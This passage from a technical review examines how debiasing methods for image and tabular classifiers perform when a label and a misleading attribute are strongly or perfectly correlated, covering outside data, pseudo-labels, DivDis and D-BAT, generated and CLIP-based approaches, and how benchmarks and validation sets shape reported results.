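| Adult | original set without income labels | 74.9% | 57.6% |

Adding FFHQ, a separate collection of face photographs, raises balanced accuracy by about five points, but the classifier still gets fewer than half of the conflicting photographs right. The two scores imply about 96% accuracy on the aligned half, so the classifier still relies heavily on sex. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the original CelebA data, which includes blond men, scores 75.9% on the same balanced test.

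The results are similar across the 23 CelebA labels. Average balanced accuracy rises from the baseline's 59.0% to 63.4% with FFHQ and 63.8% with generated faces, while ordinary training on the original data reaches 78.1%. Attribute labels from outside the biased set therefore recover about a quarter of the accuracy that ordinary training loses when the conflicting photographs are missing.

The much larger gain on Adult comes from unusually convenient outside data. Li and colleagues used the balanced training set from which they had made the biased one, with the income labels removed. Sex and income are unrelated in the balanced set, and its records come from the same census as the biased set. Someone who has only a biased dataset will rarely have such data.

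The filter also leaves much of the attribute in place. In a separate test, with a filter trained on the original CelebA data, a classifier still recognised sex in 84.7% of the filtered photographs, compared with 98.3% without filtering. Setting the reconstruction weight to zero lowered this to 70.9%, but it also lowered average accuracy on the 23 labels from 81.6% to 43.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested how biased the outside data can be before the filter stops helping. They kept the correlation between digit and colour perfect in the training set and gradually strengthened it in the outside digits. The filter beat the baseline when the outside digits were randomly coloured, but it kept an advantage only as long as their colour variance was moderately above zero. They list this sensitivity as a limitation. Perfect balance does not seem necessary, though, since FFHQ helped without any attempt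 to balance it.

### Labels guessed by a biased classifier

The other debiasing methods need a label for every training example, so they can't use outside data that has only attribute labels. Li and colleagues got around this with pseudo-labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on the biased set, used its predictions as labels for the outside data, and trained every method on the two sets together. Accuracy on conflicting test examples rose for every method:

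| Method | CelebA, before | CelebA, with pseudo-labels | Adult, before | Adult, with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.9% | 35.3% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| LNL | 29.7% | 40.6% | 0.4% | 46.8% |
| Domain-independent | 33.9% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 54.1% |
| LfF | 30.5% | 45.5% | 0.8% | 51.3% |
| EnD | 31.3% | 42.9% | 1.2% | 56.8% |
| CSAD | 29.1% | 46.5% | 1.4% | 56.8% |
| BCL | 33.4% | 46.9% | 0.5% | 57.5% |
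| Filter, already using outside data | 47.2% | 48.7% | 57.6% | 60.6% |

Labels from a biased classifier can still help, and a rough calculation on faces suggests why. The baseline correctly classifies about 34% of conflicting photographs and 98% of aligned ones. If it labelled 500 outside photographs of each kind with the same accuracy, it would get about 170 conflicting ones right and about 9 aligned ones wrong. Only these 179 would have pseudo-labels that break the usual pairing with sex, and 95% of those labels would be correct. The other 330 conflicting photographs would get the wrong label and look aligned. Debiasing methods therefore have some correctly labelled exceptions to learn from, and they gain 11 to 17 points, while the baseline gains little more than one.

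The same reasoning makes the results on Adult puzzling. The records added there are all conflicting, and the classifier that labels them gets only 1.2% of conflicting test records right. If it does no better on the 3,538 conflicting records in the original training set, it labels about 42 of them correctly and gives the rest the label that matches their sex. Adding records with these labels should mostly reinforce the correlation. Either the pseudo-labels were much more accurate than 1.2%, or the gains have some other cause.

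*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) tested self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions (pseudo-labels) on unlabelled data, on tasks where the unlabelled data did not have the misleading correlation. A standard network and BagNet, which classifies images from small patches, did not improve significantly. A model biased towards shapes did improve, because its predictions on the unlabelled images already departed from the correlation. Pseudo-labels can teach other models about images that break the correlation only if some model first labels those images correctly.

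### Classifiers that disagree on unlabelled data

A different approach is to learn several rules that fit the biased data and let a person choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It has one shared network with several final classifiers, or heads. Each head must fit the labelled training set, but the heads' predictions should be independent of each other on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. With N heads, the loss is

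$$\sum_i L_{\text{task}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. Training the heads to be independent is better than training them to disagree as much as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to a chosen mix, so that no head gives every image the same label.

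In the hair task, one head could learn hair and the other sex. They would then disagree on blond men and non-blond women, and a person who labels a few of those photographs can tell which head to keep. DivDis asks for labels where the heads disagree most, 16 of them by default. In one experiment a single label was enough, while randomly chosen images required up to 32. For random labels, Lee, Yao and Finn prove that

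$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two heads. With two heads, a 30-point difference and δ = 5%, that is 98 labels.

To test DivDis at a perfect correlation, they removed all conflicting examples from several training sets. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Label | Misleading attribute | Baseline | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
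|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | background | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | smiling | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | – | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0% | – | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

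The table omits two of JTT's scores because the paper's tables give inconsistent results for JTT on faces. DivDis performs best on five of the six tasks, but on wavy hair it does worse than both ordinary training and group DRO.

This comparison is uneven because only DivDis receives unlabelled target data and extra labels. Lee, Yao and Finn also ran a fairer comparison on bird and face data, in which two other methods could train on labelled target examples: ordinary training, and retraining only the last layer of a biased network. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128. The labels alone were not enough, since using them to choose between two networks trained separately on the bird data gave a worst-group accuracy of just 36.0%.

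Another experiment varied the strength of the correlation, using images that place a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a car or truck. The label is the vehicle, and the digit is the easier feature to learn. At a perfect correlation, the baseline, JTT and group DRO did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. The differences shrank as the correlation weakened and the training data became more like the target data. This reverses the usual pattern, in which debiasing loses its advantage as the correlation approaches certainty.

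DivDis is less impressive at moderate correlations. Its worst-group accuracy on blond hair in the original CelebA data was 55.0%, compared with JTT's 81.1%, although DivDis does better when neither method can use attribute labels to choose its settings.

DivDis also struggles when many features predict the label. Lee, Yao and Finn tested it on collages of four small images, each of which alone determined the label in training. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the handwritten digit but 53.4% for the vehicle photograph, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on the vehicle alone. On chest X-rays, where a drain used to treat a collapsed lung often indicates the diagnosis, DivDis raised the AUROC for patients without a drain only from 0.717 to 0.737.

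### Dependence on the unlabelled data and the network

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined when this approach works by comparing DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image. If the first network has learned sex, a perfect hair classifier disagrees with it on all the conflicting photographs and no others. So D-BAT works best when all the unlabelled photographs are conflicting, and DivDis works best when half of them are.

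Benoit and colleagues prove this for points in a square, where the label depends on the horizontal position and the attribute on the vertical one. In their example, a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other finds the correct boundary if the conflict share u of the unlabelled data is 50%. At higher shares the boundary tilts, and their formula for its angle implies an error rate on balanced data of

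$$\frac{2u-1}{4u},$$

which reaches 25% at u = 100%. D-BAT is exactly right at u = 100%. At 50%, its second classifier simply reverses the attribute rule, which makes it wrong on every training example.

On images of digits and vehicles, the wrong kind of unlabelled data cost up to 30 points of accuracy. Both methods fell to chance as the unlabelled data approached the same perfect correlation as the training set. On blond hair in CelebA, the choice between 50% and 100% mattered much less:

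| Conflict share of unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

These are average test accuracies for the better of the two classifiers. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone could always pick the better one, so their results show only whether the pair includes a good classifier.

Suitable unlabelled data do not guarantee a good candidate. Suppose two unlabelled photographs both show blond people. There are three incorrect ways to label them: blond and not blond, not blond and blond, or neither blond. Any two of these labellings agree on at most one photograph, so they count as diverse, but none is correct for more than one photograph. Benoit and colleagues extend this to n photographs and show that for some values of n, such as powers of two, there can be 2n − 1 diverse labellings that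 are all no better than chance. A network finds a useful alternative only if its design and pretraining make it more likely to learn meaningful features than arbitrary ones.

The experiments confirm how much the network matters. On the bird data with a perfect correlation, and on a collection of household objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding more classifier heads did not make up for the loss. With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy on birds of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image networks, did not predict which network would work.

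The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. D-BAT scored 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a convolutional one. When Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the convolutional one scored 77.0%.

### Generated counterexamples

Instead of looking for photographs of blond men, one can try to generate them. The four generative methods that Li and colleagues tested all use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that resemble their training data. Their accuracy on conflicting photographs depended on having some conflicting examples to learn from:

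| Method | How it creates examples | Original data | No conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 52.5% | 33.9% |
| CGN | recombines shape, texture and background | 79.8% | 31.5% |
| CAMEL | learns to translate between groups with the same label | 82.7% | 32.8% |
| BiaSwap | copies the attribute from conflicting images | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| GAN-Debiasing | shifts the generator's internal coordinates | 85.3% | 32.2% |

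CAMEL and BiaSwap have to learn or copy from conflicting photographs, so they fail without them. GAN-Debiasing, the method of Ramaswamy and colleagues, finds one direction in the generator's latent space for hair colour and another for sex. When the two sets of labels are identical, the directions are too, so moving along either one changes both hair colour and sex. CGN does use outside knowledge, but dividing an image into shape, texture and background doesn't separate hair colour from sex.

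More powerful generators have the same problem if they learn only from the biased set, because they are trained to match its distribution. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) makes use of this by training a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the biased data and then training a deliberately biased classifier on the model's mostly aligned output. The classifier isn't trained on the real images, so it can't memorise the conflicting ones and is better at exposing them later. However, the method doesn't supply any conflicting examples that the training set lacks.

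In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to infer the attribute. The model splits each image into components, and a simple classifier learns the label from them. They use the components that most influence this classifier to assign attribute labels for group DRO. On CelebA, training their two-branch network with these inferred labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 89.8% with true attribute labels and 68.5% with random ones. They tested only datasets with examples that conflict with the correlation. If hair and sex coincided perfectly, a component for hair would predict the label as well as one for sex, and the method could treat hair as the attribute to avoid.

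Image editors pretrained on other data are more promising because they may already be able to generate images of blond men. BiasEdit, by Seo and colleagues, uses such an editor, so it can create images that conflict with the bias even when the training set has none.

### Pretrained models as outside information

A pretrained model can also help without generating anything. CLIP, for example, represents images and text in the same space, so it can classify a photograph by checking whether it is closer to a description of a young person or an old one. This requires no labelled training images. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* compares several ways of using CLIP on BFFHQ, the portraits in which age is the label and sex the attribute. Worst-group accuracy was:

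| Conflict share | CLIP with text only | SEM, also text only | Linear classifier on CLIP features | Linear classifier after separating similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 37.6% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 37.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 37.6% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 95.9% |

CLIP's own text descriptions work badly because its pretraining data also contain correlations. SEM adjusts the descriptions by suppressing parts that have little to do with the class. It doesn't learn from the biased portraits, so its accuracy is about 88% at every conflict share. It should score the same without any conflicting examples, although the lowest share in the comparison is 0.5%. The word "young" specifies that the label is age, which the biased training set cannot do.

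The last column shows the paper's own method. It finds pairs of images that have different labels but very similar CLIP embeddings, and learns to move them apart. Such pairs usually share the misleading attribute, so one image is aligned and the other conflicting. The method becomes more accurate as conflicting examples become more common, and overtakes SEM when their share reaches 2%. Without conflicting examples, the pairs it needs would not exist.

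Knowledge from pretraining helps less when the misleading attribute is an artefact of the dataset. In UrbanCars, the type of car correlates with both the background and a second object that the dataset's creators pasted into the image. PRISM, which uses a language model to generate likely misleading attributes from the class names, reached a worst-group accuracy of 3.2% with a linear classifier, compared with 38.7% for the same classifier without debiasing. The class names can suggest where certain cars appear, but they give no hint of the pasted object. Naming both attributes correctly raised PRISM's accuracy only to 17.7%, probably because the directions for background and object overlap in CLIP's representation, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use.

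## Correlations in datasets in use, and the settings that papers report

Failures near a perfect correlation matter more in practice the closer real datasets come to one. Li and colleagues call strong bias common and give examples from face photographs and medicine, but by their own figures, most of these examples are far from a perfect correlation.

### How strong the correlations are

For CelebA, they list how often each of several labels applies to men and to women. The last column below converts each base-rate gap into the conflict share that would produce it in balanced data:

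| Label | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Equivalent conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 0.28% | 66% | 66 | 17% |
| Big nose | 42% | 10% | 32 | 34% |
| Wavy hair | 14% | 45% | 31 | 35% |
| Bags under eyes | 35% | 10% | 25 | 38% |
| High cheekbones | 31% | 56% | 25 | 38% |
| Blond hair | 2% | 24% | 22 | 39% |
| Pointy nose | 16% | 36% | 20 | 40% |

Heavy makeup is the strongest case, but its correlation with sex is nearly deterministic only for men. Only 234 of 84,434 men wear heavy makeup, and 99.7% of the people who wear it are women. But 40,009 women don't wear it, so the rule "women wear heavy makeup, men do not" is wrong for 20% of the people in the collection. Knowing a person's sex removes about 43% of the uncertainty about whether they wear heavy makeup.

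This label is difficult to use in practice because there are so few men with makeup. If the standard split divides them proportionally, about 190 are in the training set and 23 in the test set, and misclassifying one of those 23 lowers the group's accuracy by more than four percentage points.

*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* reverses the same pair, with sex as the label and makeup as one of the misleading attributes. The paper defines a spurious attribute as one for which H(Y|A) is near zero, but the counts above give about 0.57 bits for makeup, which is far from zero.

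The correlation is weaker still in the HIV example, where the task is to diagnose HIV from brain scans. The patients' ages are 51 ± 8.3 years, against 45 ± 17.0 for the controls. These ranges overlap heavily, although Li and colleagues call age "a very strong attribute bias" here. If both are roughly normal, a randomly chosen patient is older than a randomly chosen control only 62% of the time. With equal numbers of patients and controls, the best rule based on age alone would predict HIV for everyone between about 41 and 65, because the controls include more of the very young and the very old. It would be right 68% of the time, which corresponds to a conflict share of 32%. Age is therefore not a good predictor of HIV in this dataset, even if the difference in average age is statistically significant.

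For the Pima diabetes data, which has 768 records, they report that 352 of the people without diabetes are young and 148 are old, with the boundary at around age 30. Computing the base-rate gap would also require the ages of the people with diabetes, but these counts are enough to limit how strong the correlation can be. Even if all 268 people with diabetes were old, the rule "old people have diabetes" would be wrong for the 148 old people without it, or 19% of the dataset. Age is a risk factor for diabetes, so part of the correlation should persist wherever someone uses the classifier.

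None of these cases comes near the conflict shares of about 1% or less at which the methods broke down on faces. A small dataset can still have a share that low by chance. If 3% of a population breaks the usual pairing, a random sample of 100 people has about a 5% probability of containing no exceptions.

### What five recent method papers test

Five method papers from 2025 and 2026 show which strengths researchers choose. One is *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, which varies the conflict share on digits (10%, 5% and 1%) and also uses CelebA and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other four test each dataset at a single strength:

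- Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, introduce NSF and test it on Waterbirds, CelebA, two text datasets and the chest X-rays of CheXpert. Their main text does not say whether they reran the competing methods.
- Zhao and colleagues test their diffusion-based method, D2CP, on Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits and MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. They copy competitors' results from the original papers where they can and run the rest.
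- Fazla and Hashemi use Waterbirds, coloured digits, MetaShift and a version of UrbanCars. Most of the competing scores for the first two datasets are copied, and those for the last two come from their own runs.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, introduce CHORD and test it on the same five datasets as NSF and two sets of emotional speech. For each competitor they report the better of the published result and their own reproduction.

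None of the five reports a result with no conflicting examples. The lowest share they state is 0.5%, on Fazla and Hashemi's digits. The group counts that Zhao and colleagues publish show how much the strength varies between standard datasets, and between the parts of one dataset:

| Dataset | Conflict share, training | Conflict share, validation | Conflict share, test | Smallest test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
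| Waterbirds | 5% | 50% | 50% | 642 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45% | 44% | 50% | 180 |
| MetaShift | 31% | 31% | 29% | 65 |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 46 |

The digits are the only dataset here with a correlation near the range where methods fail, but their test set is too small to rank methods. One image in the smallest group changes that group's accuracy by 2.2 points, while D2CP leads the next-best method without attribute labels by only 1.5. The test set is also as biased as the training set, which makes average accuracy uninformative. When Zhao and colleagues trained part of their method with random attribute labels, it scored 99.06% on average and 0% on the worst group. A classifier that used only colour would get exactly the same average, because colour conflicts with the label in 94 of the 10,000 test images.

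Results copied from earlier papers are also hard to compare because the underlying networks differ. D2CP uses a vision transformer, which reaches 67.4% on CelebA's worst group with ordinary training. The NSF and CHORD papers list 47.2% for ordinary training, the same figure that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Part of the gap between D2CP's 91.8% and JTT's published 81.1% may therefore come from the network rather than the debiasing. On Waterbirds, the baseline ranges from 72.6% in the NSF paper to 81.2% in the paper by Fazla and Hashemi, who also balanced the two classes during training.

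Testing at one strength is a particular limitation for NSF, because its theory predicts that the strength matters. The method looks for conflicting examples among those whose features lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In the model that *Let Samples Speak* analyses, this works if

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,B^2 > 1,$$

where B is the size of the attribute feature relative to the intended one. At ε = 45%, B must exceed 3.2, while at ε = 0.5% anything slightly above 1 is enough. NSF should therefore find conflicting examples more easily as the correlation strengthens, up to the point where there are none to find. The method skips any class in which no example lies closer to another class, so in this model it would have nothing to correct at a perfect correlation.

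On CelebA, NSF and CHORD both work whether hair colour is the label and sex the protected attribute, or the reverse. CHORD raises worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 89.1% when predicting hair colour and from 87.2% to 96.0% when predicting sex. It can improve both tasks because 45% of the training photographs don't follow the correlation between hair colour and sex.

### Validation sets that supply the missing information

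Researchers use a validation set to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. If it contains examples that conflict with the correlation in the training set, it can provide information that the training set lacks. For example, if hair colour and sex coincide throughout the training set, a single validation photograph of a blond man, labelled "blond", is enough to distinguish a network that recognises hair from one that recognises sex.

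Selection is limited to the networks that training produced, so a better validation set won't help if every run learned to rely on sex. But the runs usually differ somewhat, and choosing well can make a large difference, as it did for JTT and LfF on CelebA.

Descriptions of what a method requires often leave out the group labels used for validation. Zhao and colleagues list D2CP as using no group labels, yet they report the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and calculating that accuracy requires group labels. The NSF paper lists JTT as using no attribute labels for validation, while the CHORD paper, by some of the same authors, lists it as using them.

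NSF and CHORD avoid this kind of selection by reporting the last checkpoint, but they use the validation images more directly. NSF learns its correction from them, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* describes retraining CHORD's final classifier on them, in both cases without attribute labels. This matters a great deal on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 599 conflicting images, including 133 waterbirds on land. The much larger training set has 240, including 56 waterbirds on land. Background and bird type are unrelated in the validation set, so even ordinary retraining on it should reduce the reliance on background.

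Neither paper's main results include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of CHORD's 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from the method. The CelebA result is more convincing because its validation photographs are about as biased as its training photographs. In one CelebA experiment, retraining on a simple balance of correctly and incorrectly classified images gave 44.4%, while a basic version of CHORD starting from the same division of the images gave 82.3%.

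### How benchmarks and settings change the ranking

The best method differs between datasets, even with the same selection rule. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

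They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three. Its group accuracies after ordinary training have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, which leaves debiasing methods little gap between groups to close.

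To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare groups. They then compare how probable each network considers the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid \text{ordinary network})}.$$

A high K means that the correlation causes much of the difficulty and that reweighting can fix it. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA raised K. Across datasets, however, the strength of the correlation predicts K poorly. CelebA has a K of 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, although the base-rate gap is 22 points in CelebA and 84 in Waterbirds. K also depends on how easily the network learns the attribute and the label, which a conflict share doesn't measure.

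K should also fail as a measure of difficulty when the correlation is perfect. With no conflicting examples, there are no rare conflicting groups to reweight, so the two networks would be nearly the same and K would be close to zero, as if the correlation did no harm. A sweep therefore can't rely on K alone.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. This did better than choosing by average results on four of eight datasets, mostly by small margins, and tied on one. On MetaShift, it picked a method that scored 72.3% when another scored 80.0%. They selected every model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their rankings apply only where such data exist.

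Rankings can change within a single dataset too. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, compared seven fairness methods on seven tabular datasets while varying the batch size, learning rate and network. An earlier benchmark with one fixed configuration had favoured HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between predictions and the attribute. On the Adult income data, two other methods matched or beat it under other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well did not converge, while two previously unremarkable adversarial methods gave good results.

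HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of examples within a batch, which may explain why it did less well on two small datasets that used small batches. After a search over settings, several methods offered similar trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity on almost every dataset. That comparison kept the best runs across random seeds as well as settings, which overstates the performance of methods with erratic results.

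Ganesh and colleagues' results show that a ranking of methods obtained with one configuration may not hold under another, and Li and colleagues used settings chosen for weaker correlations throughout their sweeps. But Ganesh and colleagues did not vary the strength of the correlation, and they measured demographic parity instead of accuracy on conflicting examples, so their results don't show that tuning would make a failing method work near a perfect correlation.

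### Designing an informative sweep

A sweep should space its conflict shares on a logarithmic scale, for example 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Steps of one percentage point would leave the range below 1% empty, where most of the change happens. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so perfect correlation has to be tested in a separate run.

A sweep needs both a series with a fixed total size and a series that adds aligned examples while keeping the number of conflicting ones fixed, to separate the effect of the share of conflicting examples from the effect of their number. The settings need tuning at every correlation strength, with the same search budget for each method and for the baseline. The validation set used for tuning should have the same correlation as the training set. If it doesn't, the paper should state how many conflicting examples the validation set contains and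 count them as extra data.

Papers should report accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting test examples. They should also repeat training from scratch at each correlation strength, with a new set of conflicting training examples drawn for each run. With ten such examples, the result may depend on which ten are drawn. CHORD's main results average ten runs, but these retrain only the final classifier on the same fixed features, so the spread across runs leaves out most of the variation from training.

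The following example is invented. Two methods, A and B, know which of 20,000 training images are conflicting and give those images extra weight. Method A recalculates the weight at each conflict share so that conflicting images always make up half of the total weight. Method B uses a fixed weight of 20, which its designers chose at a share of 5%. Accuracy on conflicting test images, averaged over five runs, is:

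| Conflict share | Conflicting images | B's weight on conflicting images | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 51% | 62% | 81% | 80% |
| 2% | 400 | 29% | 45% | 74% | 69% |
| 1% | 200 | 17% | 31% | 68% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 9% | 20% | 61% | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If individual runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The methods are therefore tied at 5%, and A is clearly better at 0.5%. Testing only at 5% would make them look equivalent, and a sweep with fixed settings would make A look more robust.

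Retuning B at 0.5% would raise its weight from 20 to about 199, making it the same as A and removing the difference between them. Both would still score 20 points lower than at 5%. To find out why, one could train on 200,000 images with the same 0.5% share, which again gives 1,000 conflicting images. If accuracy returned to about 80%, the methods had lacked conflicting examples. If it stayed near 61%, the low share itself would be the more likely cause.
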